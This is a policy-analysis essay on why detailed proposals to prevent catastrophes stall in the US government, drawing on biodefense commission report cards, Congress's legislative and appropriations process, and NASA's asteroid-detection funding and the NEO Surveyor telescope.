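# Why detailed proposals to prevent catastrophes stall, and what that implies for AI policy

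## How a proposal becomes policy

Governments often ask experts how to prevent rare but very destructive disasters, such as pandemics, asteroid impacts, months-long blackouts and, more recently, harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the resulting plans are detailed enough to name an agency, a budget and a deadline, but governments have ignored many of them, left them unfunded, weakened them or dropped them a few years later. For example, every US administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan for biological threats, according to *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), a report by a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Congress has fully funded none of them, and no administration has fully carried one out.

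### Four fields

Biodefense deals with germs that spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released on purpose. The usual proposals are earlier detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, closer oversight of risky laboratories, and synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer. Many of the plans come from expert commissions. The *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2024) says that COVID-19 would have taken a smaller toll had the country promptly adopted the 33 recommendations in the first edition, eight years earlier. That claim can't be checked, and it comes from the commission that drafted the plan. There is firmer evidence of what the government did. George (2023), testifying to a House hearing for the commission, credited the government with several steps, including a national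 strategy in 2018, but said that most of the recommendations were unaddressed or only partly addressed when the pandemic began. The commission has since lengthened its list to 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

A large asteroid or comet could destroy a city or a region, and a very large one could threaten civilization. With years of warning, a spacecraft might push the object off course, so proposals concentrate on telescopes that would find dangerous objects early. These proposals come mainly from astronomers, scientific academies and NASA's advisers. RAND (2024), a research institute, included asteroids and comets among six global hazards it assessed for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND expects this risk to hold steady but catastrophic risk overall to grow in the coming decade.

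The power grid could suffer a blackout that covers a large area and lasts for weeks or months. A severe solar storm could cause one by driving electric currents through long transmission lines and overheating the large transformers connected to them, which can take a year or more to replace. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a cyberattack, sabotage or extreme cold could also cause one. Engineers, congressional commissions and federal regulators have proposed protective equipment, spare transformers and binding technical rules for power companies.

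AI safety is the youngest of these fields. Its proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These models might help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, or might pursue goals that their operators did not intend and cannot easily correct. Researchers, advocacy groups, legislators and some AI companies have proposed that developers test models for these dangers, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and allow outside audits.

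### From report to law

An expert report has no legal force. Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill in Congress, so the experts first need a sponsor, and even with one their proposal is unlikely to become law. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and about 300 become law.

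The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a convenient example because it covered catastrophic risks in general. The bill called for a committee drawn from across the government, a report to Congress on catastrophic risks within a year and every ten years after that, a response strategy, and a national exercise to test it. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill on June 23, 2022. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Peters chaired. The committee approved an amended text by voice vote on August 3, according to its 2022 report on the bill.

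Having the chair as a sponsor helped a great deal. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair largely decides which ones get a hearing or a vote (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*). A chair can stop a bill by taking no action on it. In the 1960s Abraham Ribicoff, a junior senator, proposed federal safety rules for cars. His bill had 12 cosponsors but stalled in committee. The chair, Warren Magnuson, then introduced his own bill with much of the same language. It became law in 1966, which LegBranch attributes to his control of the agenda.

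A bill that leaves committee may still never get a vote. In the House, the leaders of the majority party decide what reaches the floor. Most bills that get there go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate gives individual members more power. Its leader usually asks for unanimous consent to take up a bill, and a senator can place a "hold" on it by signaling an objection. The leader can get around the objection with a cloture vote, which limits debate, but cloture usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days of floor time. For a little-known bill about a disaster that may never come, getting the floor time may be harder than getting the votes, since leaders have other uses for that time.

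Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service describes overrides as rare.

Congress put a version of the Portman–Peters bill in the annual defense authorization act, so the bill did not have to pass through these stages alone. The committee had filed its written report on December 13, 2022, about three weeks before that Congress ended, when any bill still pending would die. President Biden signed the defense act on December 23. The act is the standard example of a must-pass bill because Congress enacts it nearly every year, and members therefore try to attach other measures to it. Thomas, of the American Institute of Physics, noted that the 2022 act was the 62nd in a row.

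This route is common. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) traced what they call hitchhikers, bills whose whole text became law inside another bill. Writing for LegBranch, they said hitchhikers made up about half of all bills enacted over two decades. Hitchhikers more often have sponsors from the minority party or outside the leadership. They are also less visible, and the three political scientists think this makes colleagues more likely to judge them on their merits. Counting failed stand-alone bills would therefore overstate how often ideas fail.

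A bill's text can change before it becomes law. The committee's version required the president to report to Congress, but the U.S. Code gives that duty to the secretary of homeland security, in coordination with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The first report was due by December 23, 2023. RAND's assessment, prepared to inform the government's response to the law, came out in the autumn of 2024, after that deadline. And this was an easy law to pass. It put no obligations on companies or states, and the Congressional Budget Office expected no effect on direct spending, although it did not estimate what the work would cost agencies out of their annual budgets.

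Must-pass bills can also carry a much longer list of ideas. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that includes sitting members of Congress, published its plan in April 2025. The commission counted 26 provisions signed into law by June 1, 2026 that reflected its recommendations in full or in part (NSCEB 2026). The older biodefense plans made much slower progress. But much of the commission's program aims to help the American biotechnology industry compete with China, through measures such as prizes and industrial funds, and these create beneficiaries who will lobby for them.

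### Money, rules and enforcement

A signed law may still have no funding. Congress separates authorization, the law that permits or orders a program, from appropriation, the law that pays for it. The House wrote this separation into its rules in 1837 and the Senate followed in 1850, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), which traces the House rule to complaints that policy disputes were delaying spending bills. The appropriations committees in the two chambers make the funding decisions. Each committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one funding bill a year (Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*). A plan's supporters must therefore persuade a different set of legislators, and persuade them again the next year.

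Congress may give an authorized program less money than the law envisaged, or none, even when the law specifies "not less than" a certain sum. The agency generally cannot fill the gap with money meant for something else. Saturno explains that its legal duty remains, which leaves the agency with an unfunded mandate, an obligation to do work it cannot pay for. Congress can also use a spending bill to forbid an agency to spend anything on writing or enforcing a particular rule, even one that an earlier law requires, and so halt a policy without repealing it.

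Programs can also keep their funding after their authorization expires. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) found 512 expired authorizations whose programs were still linked to funding for 2026, worth $494 billion in all. An expired authorization therefore seldom ends a program, though it can leave the program stuck with an old design. The main US law on pandemic preparedness lapsed at the end of 2023, and many of its powers have since depended on temporary extensions. As a result, key parts of the country's pandemic policy date from before COVID-19, as Reiling (2026) observes in *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*.

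Safety laws usually leave the technical detail to an agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments, responds to them and issues a final version, often after several years. The White House can hold up a major rule during its review. Companies or states can ask a court to strike the rule down, and Congress can cancel a recent one by majority vote if the president agrees. Enforcing the rule then takes inspectors, penalties and officials willing to use them. A new administration can leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In some areas it is unclear who would enforce a rule. Friedrichs found that no single US body oversees biological research laboratories, because several departments are each responsible for part of the job.

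### Routes that avoid Congress

A president can issue an executive order, which directs federal agencies to use powers they already have. It needs no vote and can take effect at once, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Saturno notes that under House rules, an executive order does not by itself authorize an appropriation unless it derives from a statute.

A regulator that already has legal power over an industry can act without a new law. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the drafting of a reliability standard, a binding technical rule for the power system. Companies can challenge these orders in court, and presidents change the commission's membership over time.

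A proposal can also become law at the state level. Its supporters need to persuade only one legislature and one governor, and a large state's rule can change what companies do across the country if they would rather not run a separate product for that state. But the governor can veto the bill, a court can block the law, and Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

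### Why prevention is hard in principle

Farm subsidies and highways go through all these steps too, and Congress funds them every year. Prevention faces further obstacles. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, and some measure would cut that chance in half. The measure would save an average of $5 billion a year, so it would be well worth $1 billion a year. But over an official's four-year term, it would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster only from about 96 percent to about 98 percent. The official will almost certainly see no disaster either way, and voters can't tell whether the measure made a difference, but they can see the $1 billion a year in the budget. If the measure takes ten years to build, its benefits begin after the official has left office.

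Prevention is also often what economists call a public good, meaning that the provider cannot exclude anyone from the benefit and that one person's protection leaves no less for others. Deflecting an asteroid protects people who paid nothing for the telescope, including people in other countries. Everyone therefore has some reason to let others pay, and few have enough at stake to lobby for the measure. But a company that would have to pay for a safety rule knows what it stands to lose.

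Officials recognize the problem. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unforeseeable exception. Biodefense specialists speak of a cycle of "panic and neglect" (Axios, *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*, 2024).

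Some interviewees doubted that bad incentives explain everything. One thought that legislators were overloaded, like "single parents with three jobs". If so, a ready-made text might get through where a general warning would not. Another interviewee had done something similar. He won over a senior congressional aide, whose boss had little interest in the subject, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant sum to research on ethics. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, so their study cannot show how common such successes are.

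All four fields face these handicaps, so they cannot explain why some preventive measures pass and others stall. Four features might explain it. A proposal may do better if it is cheap, or if its costs fall on people who will not organize against it. It may also help if the public and politicians are paying attention to the danger, as they often do after a disaster. A proposal may have a better chance if one public body has the legal power, money and staff to carry it out, and will take the blame if it fails. Finally, it may do better if the companies it would affect support it, or at least do not fight it.

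Most of the cases that can test these ideas are American, and the American system has an unusual number of points at which a bill can be blocked. In Britain, a government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass both its bill and the budget to pay for it, so lessons about Senate holds or unfunded authorizations will not apply directly there. Lessons about cost and public attention may apply more widely. Nathan and Hyams interviewed people from the British government, the United Nations and the European Commission as well as from Washington, and the Americans were not the only ones who complained about short-term incentives. But sixteen interviews are weak evidence, and a finding from the American cases would need testing elsewhere before anyone relied on it in London or Brussels.

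## Careful specification and stalling defined

Testing the four features requires defining "detailed proposal" and "failure", and the definition of failure can change the result a great deal. For example, in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense graded the government's progress on the commission's own proposals. The success rate is 3 percent if the proposals marked as partly done count as failures, and 68 percent if they count as successes.

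### What a carefully specified proposal contains

A carefully specified proposal states who must act, what they must do, at what threshold, by when, at whose cost, and with what penalty if they don't. The threshold is the number or condition that triggers a duty or shows that someone has met it, such as a minimum share of a budget. The cost matters because the people who would bear it are likely to object. Without a penalty, an agency can miss its deadline and lose nothing. Few proposals contain all six parts, so specification is a matter of degree.

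The biodefense commission published its first list of recommendations in October 2015, when it was called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2015). It divided the 33 recommendations into 87 action items, named an official or institution to carry out each one, and judged that the government could finish them within one, three or five years.

Two of these items show how much the level of detail varied. One was for the White House to "institutionalize One Health", the idea that governments should manage human, animal and environmental health together. The other was for Congress to limit overhead in the Hospital Preparedness Program, which makes federal grants to get hospitals ready for emergencies.

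| Part | One Health | Limit on overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | White House, with the vice president directing a review | Congress |
| Action | Bring animal and environmental health into biodefense planning | Amend the Public Health Service Act |
| Threshold | None | At least 97 percent of the program's funds go directly to grantees |
| Deadline | Five years at most | One year |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated, but the health department would keep less for administration |
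| Penalty | None | None |

Anyone with a budget document can check whether the program meets the limit on overhead. For fiscal year 2021, the administration requested about $257.6 million for the program, including $26.1 million, or 10.1 percent, for overhead. A 3 percent cap would have allowed about $7.7 million.

The One Health item is much harder to check. It called for "a new level of understanding, planning, and operating" across the government. By January 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was running a network of agencies that had begun a five-year plan. Congress had also told the health department that its security strategy must cover diseases that pass between animals and people. The agencies had acted, but the item didn't specify how much action was enough. The commission graded both items "partial action", although Congress had never enacted the limit on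 overhead.

### The stages of adoption

A successful proposal goes through five stages: someone proposes it; a law, rule or presidential order makes it binding; the legislature funds it; an agency puts it into operation; and the agency is still running it years later. Proposals that need no new money can skip the funding stage. A proposal stalls when it fails to reach the next stage within the time set by its authors or by law. A stall is not always a mistake, since some proposals are bad ideas.

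The national biodefense strategy shows how a proposal can move quickly through one stage and stall at another. The panel asked for a single strategy in 2015. Congress required one in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, and the White House published it in September 2018. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found that the plan for carrying it out assigned no specific responsibilities and set no timelines. The administration was due to release a fuller proposal in late 2019 but never did.

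The president had also ordered a yearly assessment of biodefense programs, the first due by June 15, 2019. Officials submitted it in December 2020, well into the pandemic. By then the strategy had been formally binding for two years, but agencies had made little progress in carrying it out.

### Seven ways to stall

Officials can ignore a proposal, meaning that nobody with the power to adopt it takes it up. For example, the panel wanted a full review of biodefense every four years. By 2021 Congress had passed no law requiring one, and the executive branch had shown no interest.

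They can also consider a proposal and block it. The panel wanted the government to give emergency workers and their families medicine kits in advance. The CDC declined, citing doubts about sustaining the program, the risk of drug-resistant microbes, and the danger that children or pets would get into the kits. These are real objections, and the CDC may have been right.

Officials weaken a proposal when they adopt a lesser version of it. For example, the panel asked the director of national intelligence to appoint a manager who would deal only with biological threats. The director instead gave the job to the manager for all weapons of mass destruction, who already covered biological weapons.

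Studying a proposal can also take the place of acting on it. The panel wanted Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programs, to tie hospital funding to standards for biological emergencies. In 2019 the agency that runs them held a workshop with the National Academies of Sciences on possible incentives, but by 2021 it had not tied any funding to such standards.

Congress can order something without funding it, as it did in 2005 when it told NASA to find most of the larger near-Earth asteroids. It can also order a plan that nobody has to fund. The health department must regularly estimate what it needs over five years for vaccines, drugs and other medical defenses. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the department's preparedness office, covers fiscal years 2025 to 2029 but came out in July 2026, nine months after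 the first of those years ended. According to its cover letter, the estimate reflects assessed need and does not replace the president's budget request.

A program or its funding lapses when its legal term ends and Congress does not renew it. Project BioShield buys medical defenses against biological weapons and other threats, for which the government is often the only customer. Congress once funded it ten years in advance, which assured companies of a buyer. That funding expired in 2013, and Congress went back to funding the project one year at a time.

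Finally, a later government can reverse a policy. The Obama administration set up a White House office for global health security and biodefense, the first Trump administration eliminated it, and the Biden administration restored it. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the specialist staff dwindled again after President Trump returned to office.

One proposal can stall in several of these ways, and the categories overlap slightly. They are still more useful than the single label "not implemented", because each suggests a different remedy. For example, supporters of an unfunded program need to persuade the appropriations committees, while supporters of an ignored proposal first need to find a sponsor.

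### The biodefense commission's record

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has published two sets of grades. *Biodefense Indicators* (2016) covers the 46 items that the commission thought the government could finish within a year. The 2021 set covers all 87 items, using information up to January of that year, and adds a grade for emergency steps against COVID-19 that officials might later abandon.

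| Grade | December 2016 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2 (4%) | 3 (3%) |
| Partial action | 17 (37%) | 56 (64%) |
| Crisis action | not used | 6 (7%) |
| Inaction | 27 (59%) | 22 (25%) |
| Total | 46 | 87 |

In 2015 the panel concluded that the government could carry out all 87 items within five years. By that standard, 84 items stalled if only completed ones count as successes. If partial action also counts, the government succeeded on 59 items, or 68 percent. Including the emergency steps raises the share to 75 percent.

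The "partial" grade covers very different amounts of progress. Under one item, the Department of Homeland Security was to offer anthrax vaccine to emergency workers. Congress authorized a pilot program in 2016, and by September 2020 more than 1,000 volunteers had received doses. Under another item, the White House was to include the Federal Emergency Management Agency in planning for cleanup after a biological attack. The commission found no sign that this had happened but still recorded partial action. In 2016 it gave the same grade to a proposal that had only been included in two bills, neither of which Congress had voted on.

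Other grades are too harsh. The commission wanted cabinet departments to rank emerging diseases by the danger they pose. It noted that the CDC had "partially" addressed this in 2017 by applying a ranking tool to the United States, but still recorded the item as inaction. Another grader could reasonably move several items into or out of the partial group.

An item marked as completed can later be downgraded if Congress has to meet it every year. The panel asked Congress to fund grants for state and local health departments at the level authorized in law or the level the president requested, whichever was higher. The commission marked this as completed in 2016, when Congress exceeded both. It lowered the grade to partial in 2021. Congress had provided $675 million for 2020, $10 million less than the law authorized, and $695 million for 2021, $10 million more than authorized.

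The commission is also grading its own work. The Atlantic Council, the think tank that now houses it, describes it as privately funded. The commission has some reason to find work left undone, since that justifies its existence, and some reason to show that governments listen to it. It based the 2016 grades on contacts with officials and on public documents. The short explanation it published for each grade is more informative than the totals.

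The 2024 edition makes comparison over time harder, because a government that did the same amount of work could get a lower score on the longer list. The commission increased the number of action items from 87 to 185 while adding only three recommendations, so the average recommendation now has about five items, up from fewer than three.

The claim that no biodefense plan since 1996 has been fully funded or carried out has a similar problem. It comes from *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, by Friedrichs and three co-authors, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published on February 4, 2026, and which was reprinted as *American Biodefense*. Few large government plans of any kind would meet the standard of "fully," and the claim fits both a plan that got almost nothing and one that got most of what it needed.

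### What would be a normal success rate?

About 3 percent of bills in Congress become law, by LegBranch's figures. By contrast, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has generally reported in its annual performance reports that agencies carry out 70 to 80 percent of its recommendations within four years.

Neither of these two figures is a sound comparison for the commission's record, although its two possible success rates happen to fall close to them. Its proposals did about as well as an ordinary bill if only completed items count, and nearly as well as a GAO recommendation if partial action counts too.

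Bills are a poor measure of stalling because members introduce many of them to make a point or please a constituency, and often introduce the same text in both chambers. Counting new laws also misses measures passed as part of larger bills, such as the 2022 act on catastrophic risks. Most importantly, the commission noted in 2016 that few of its recommendations needed a new law. A president or a cabinet secretary could have carried out most of them without Congress, except for the funding.

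GAO's recommendations are usually much narrower. Its auditors typically ask one agency to fix a problem in an existing program, show the agency a draft, and follow up for years. GAO itself decides whether the agency has done enough. The biodefense commission asked presidents to change who holds power in the White House and asked Congress to reorganize its own oversight, and it had no official standing to press either.

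A better comparison would be proposals of similar ambition from other expert commissions, graded by outsiders after the same number of years. The congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse, a threat to the power grid, is an obvious candidate, but people dispute its record too.

### The case for detail

The main argument for detailed proposals is that political opportunities are short. A policy window, when a problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide, may close before anyone can draft a bill. Supporters who already have a text can attach it to a must-pass bill.

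The biodefense strategy fits this account. In May 2016 the Obama White House told Congress that existing directives made a comprehensive strategy unnecessary. But the House's defense authorization bill already required one, as did a separate Senate bill. The defense bill became law, and the next administration wrote the strategy. If the requirement had not been in a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass, the White House's objection might have ended the matter.

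Detail also lets people say that someone has failed. They could call the first biodefense assessment 18 months late only because the president's order included a date. Such detail doesn't force an agency to act, but it gives auditors, reporters and legislators something definite to ask about.

The grades also provide a little evidence. Three of the 46 one-year items were requests for Congress to fund an existing program at the level already set in law, which is about as precise as a request can be. Two of them were the only ones of the 46 completed by December 2016, and the third was partly completed. But these programs already had staff and grant recipients who wanted the money, and the requests did not threaten anyone's authority. Those advantages may explain the result better than precision.

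### The case against detail

A precise proposal gives opponents details to attack. In 2016 a House bill included the 3 percent limit on hospital program overhead. The Committee on Energy and Commerce voted to remove it because some members doubted that it would fix the program's inefficiencies. A vaguer request to cut waste might have survived the committee. The health department told the commission that limiting the states would do more good, because the states kept about 21 percent of the money while the department kept about 5.6 percent.

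In this case, though, the critics had a good point, and the exact figure helped make it clear. The department later capped grant recipients' administrative spending at 18 percent in 2019 and 15 percent in 2020. The caps targeted the larger loss, although nothing shows that the earlier argument led to them.

Naming an official can also stall a proposal. The most important recommendation of the panel, later renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense. Vice President Biden met the panel in December 2015 and agreed that the White House could manage the problem better, but the administration created a senior post on the National Security Council staff instead. The commission graded this as inaction. By 2021 it accepted that neither of the previous two administrations had liked the idea, and it proposed a deputy national security advisor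 overseen by the vice president. In 2024 it asked Congress to put the national security advisor in charge of biodefense by law.

If the panel had asked only for stronger White House leadership, it could have counted the new post as a success in 2016, though a short-lived one, since the next administration eliminated the directorate. Almost any activity can partly satisfy a vague proposal, while a specific one can clearly fail. Specific proposals may therefore appear to stall more often even when they achieve just as much, which makes it hard to judge whether detail helps.

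Details also go out of date. The panel asked the White House to finish a plan for carrying out its 2012 strategy on detecting outbreaks, but the 2018 biodefense strategy effectively replaced that strategy. Another recommendation set out how officials should prepare for a conference on the biological weapons treaty in late 2016, and was useless once the conference ended. AI proposals that depend on a fixed amount of computing power have the same weakness, because the technology changes faster than most laws.

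Even a plan that avoids these problems may not be funded. The Biden administration's 2022 biodefense strategy named lead agencies, unlike the 2018 version. The administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to fund it, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, prefers the 2022 version for naming the agencies, but he thinks neither strategy changed much because the budgets stayed the same.

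Mauroni gives no budget figures to support this. Friedrichs and his co-authors give figures for a later year, reporting that the president's request for fiscal year 2026 would cut $3.4 billion from about $30.3 billion in existing biodefense funding. Mauroni argues that Congress prefers to keep separate funds for separate constituencies and will not let a White House office combine them. If he is right, clearer drafting would not have saved the plan, because the disagreement was over who controls the money.

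## Cost and who pays: asteroid detection

The 2022 biodefense strategy stalled over money, but a proposal can also impose burdens that don't appear in the federal budget. Public spending is what taxpayers pay through an appropriation. Compliance cost is what companies spend to obey a rule, as when utilities buy equipment to meet a reliability standard. Officials who back a measure can also lose votes, allies, or time they could have spent on something else.

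A measure that costs the government little can still shift power among officials or impose costs on companies. Putting the vice president in charge of biodefense would have cost almost nothing and asked nothing of companies, but it would have shifted power inside the White House, and two administrations declined to do it. The 1966 car safety law put most of its cost on carmakers.

The cost of asteroid detection is almost entirely public spending. No company has to change its products, and hardly anyone objects to the idea. The proposals still did not move quickly, which suggests that a modest cost and a lack of opponents are not enough.

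### Concentrated and diffuse costs

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a policy depend on how people expect its costs and benefits to be distributed. Costs and benefits are concentrated when they fall heavily on a few parties and diffuse when they are spread thinly over many. People with a lot at stake organize and lobby, while people who stand to gain or lose a few dollars usually don't. Because costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, there are four kinds of politics, shown here with one measure in each.

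| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics: a survey for dangerous asteroids | Client politics: Project BioShield's purchases of medical defenses |
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics: the 1966 car safety law | Interest-group politics: the 3 percent cap on overhead in hospital preparedness grants |

Client politics is the easiest kind for a measure's supporters. The few companies that sell to Project BioShield follow its budget closely, while taxpayers barely notice the expense. BioShield is also meant to protect the public, so the table is a guide to who will lobby rather than to everyone who benefits.

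Entrepreneurial politics is harder, because the companies that would pay have a strong reason to resist. Someone has to rouse the public on behalf of people who are not organized, often after a scandal or a disaster. In interest-group politics, two organized sides fight over the same thing. For example, the overhead cap would have moved about $18 million a year from the health department to the grant recipients, and the department argued against it.

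When a measure's costs and benefits are both spread across many people, no group has a strong reason to lobby for or against it. Wilson expected such a measure to pass if it reached the agenda and most people thought it worthwhile. That describes how Congress ordered NASA to look for asteroids, but not how NASA would get the money, because the search has to compete for appropriations every year with programs that do have lobbies.

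### Two goals for finding asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometer across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and an impact by one that large would do damage worldwide. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, reported in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that NASA was close to the goal in 2009, a year after the deadline. NASA has since passed it. NASA lists 874 such asteroids as found and estimates that 50 remain, which means it has found about 95 percent.

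Large asteroids are the easiest to see, and astronomers could search for them with existing telescopes. A program run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory used telescopes of a type built to track satellites, and the Air Force and NASA shared its cost. According to the National Research Council, the program discovered more than half of the near-Earth objects found from 1998 to 2004.

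Congress then set a harder goal. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, part of NASA's 2005 authorization law, required the agency to find 90 percent of the objects at least 140 meters across, which is large enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020. Finding thousands of these small, faint objects required new telescopes on the ground or in space. But the council found that little progress had been made after five years, because the administration didn't ask for new money and Congress didn't provide any.

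The two goals make a fairly good comparison. NASA was responsible for both, the same House committee had pushed for both, and their benefits were spread equally widely. NASA met the goal it could pursue with existing equipment, slightly late, and stalled on the one that needed expensive new equipment. Cost therefore seems to have mattered, but the stalled goal also involved smaller asteroids, which are harder to find, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

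### Where the money came from

For several years after the 2005 law, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. It spent more on travel for its headquarters staff, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership group that campaigns for asteroid detection. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from the budget documents he compiled.

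| Fiscal year | White House request | Actual funding | Part spent on the DART mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

The budget grew about fortyfold in ten years, but well over half of the 2019 money went to DART, a spacecraft that did not look for asteroids. NASA later crashed it into a small asteroid to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's orbit. Excluding DART, the budget rose from $3.7 million to $59 million, or about sixteenfold.

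Dreier argues that the case for the search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, so something else must explain the growth. He attributes the first two increases to plans for sending astronauts into space. In 2009 a White House review committee judged NASA's program to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one alternative destination. The administration's next budget canceled the Moon program and proposed a fivefold increase for the asteroid search, partly because astronauts might visit asteroids. In its 2014 request, NASA proposed towing a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could study it. NASA asked to double the search budget because it first had to find a suitable asteroid.

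Congress began adding money for DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to run. Dreier thinks this explains the sudden interest in Congress. In Wilson's terms, part of the program had moved from majoritarian to client politics.

An obvious rival explanation is the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. Dreier considers it unlikely because the White House had settled on its $40.5 million request before the explosion. The meteor could still have influenced Congress, which acted on the request afterward, but Congress had also met the 2012 request in full without any such event.

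The 2010 National Research Council study is a more serious challenge to Dreier's account. It appeared around the same time as the first large request, and NASA cited it there alongside the plans for astronauts. Dreier himself credits the study with laying the scientific and policy foundations for the increase, partly by giving examples of what NASA could do with larger budgets. The 2005 law had offered nothing like that, so the claim that there were no new arguments is a little too strong.

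The first increase therefore fits both explanations, but the later ones fit Dreier's better. The 2014 request came with the asteroid-towing plan but no comparable new study, and an argument for finding asteroids wouldn't explain why Congress paid for DART before NASA asked. However, search funding recovered after the government dropped the towing plan in 2017. It fell from $43.9 million that year to $35 million in 2018, then rose to $59 million in 2019. Dreier is inferring motives from dates and budget documents, and he may overstate the effect of the spaceflight plans. Most likely, the study showed what the money would buy, and people in the astronaut program and at the laboratory wanted it spent.

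### The NEO Surveyor telescope

Many of the missing asteroids are as dark as charcoal or sit in the Sun's glare, where telescopes on the ground can't see them. NEO Surveyor is a space telescope designed to detect their heat instead of the light they reflect. NASA took years to commit to building it. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reported that by December 2020 the project had spent more than five years in the first phase of design. That month NASA put off the decision to move to the next phase, saying it needed to assess how COVID-19 had affected its planetary science budget.

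The telescope had many endorsements. The National Academies had recommended an infrared space telescope in 2019, and NASA's inspector general had concluded that the agency "consistently underfunded" the asteroid search. Members of both chambers of Congress had backed the mission in legislation.

In early 2022 the Biden administration nonetheless proposed sharply cutting the telescope's funding for the following year and delaying its launch from 2026 to 2028. Congress responded with a law directing NASA to aim for March 2026 or "the earliest practicable date", which allowed NASA to launch later. In December 2022 NASA approved the telescope for final design and construction and committed to a launch by June 2028. The price was $1.2 billion, not counting the launch, up from earlier estimates of $500 million to $600 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears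 NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost* (2022).

Amy Mainzer, the scientist who leads the mission, told SpacePolicyOnline that NASA had slowed the mission's funding to cover overruns on other missions, and that the delay had raised its cost. The delay probably accounts for only part of the increase. The earlier figures were not formal commitments, and NASA said the new one allowed for technical risks and uncertain budgets.

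GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's largest projects, found that the telescope was within the cost and schedule set in 2022 but short of reserve funds. Faulty detectors and problems at a test facility had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. NASA has hired SpaceX to launch it for about $100 million. By late October 2026 engineers had fitted and tested the solar cells on its sunshade, and NASA still planned to launch in September 2027 or later, according to sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), a Japanese news article.

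NEO Surveyor also kept its funding in a much harsher budget proposal in April 2026, when the White House sought to cut NASA's science funding by 46 percent. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that would probably end, and noted that NEO Surveyor and two other large missions that kept their funding were close to launch. A nearly finished spacecraft is harder to cancel than an early design, so a program is safer once it has survived its first years.

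Ground-based telescopes have found somewhat less than half of the asteroids that Congress asked NASA to find. NASA counts 11,373 found that are larger than 140 meters and about 14,000 still to find, which puts the share found at 45 percent. In February 2026 its planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, put it at about 40 percent of some 25,000, according to The Washington Times (2026). The share has probably not changed much since then, because the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre counted fewer asteroid discoveries across all sizes in 2026 than in 2025, according to its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

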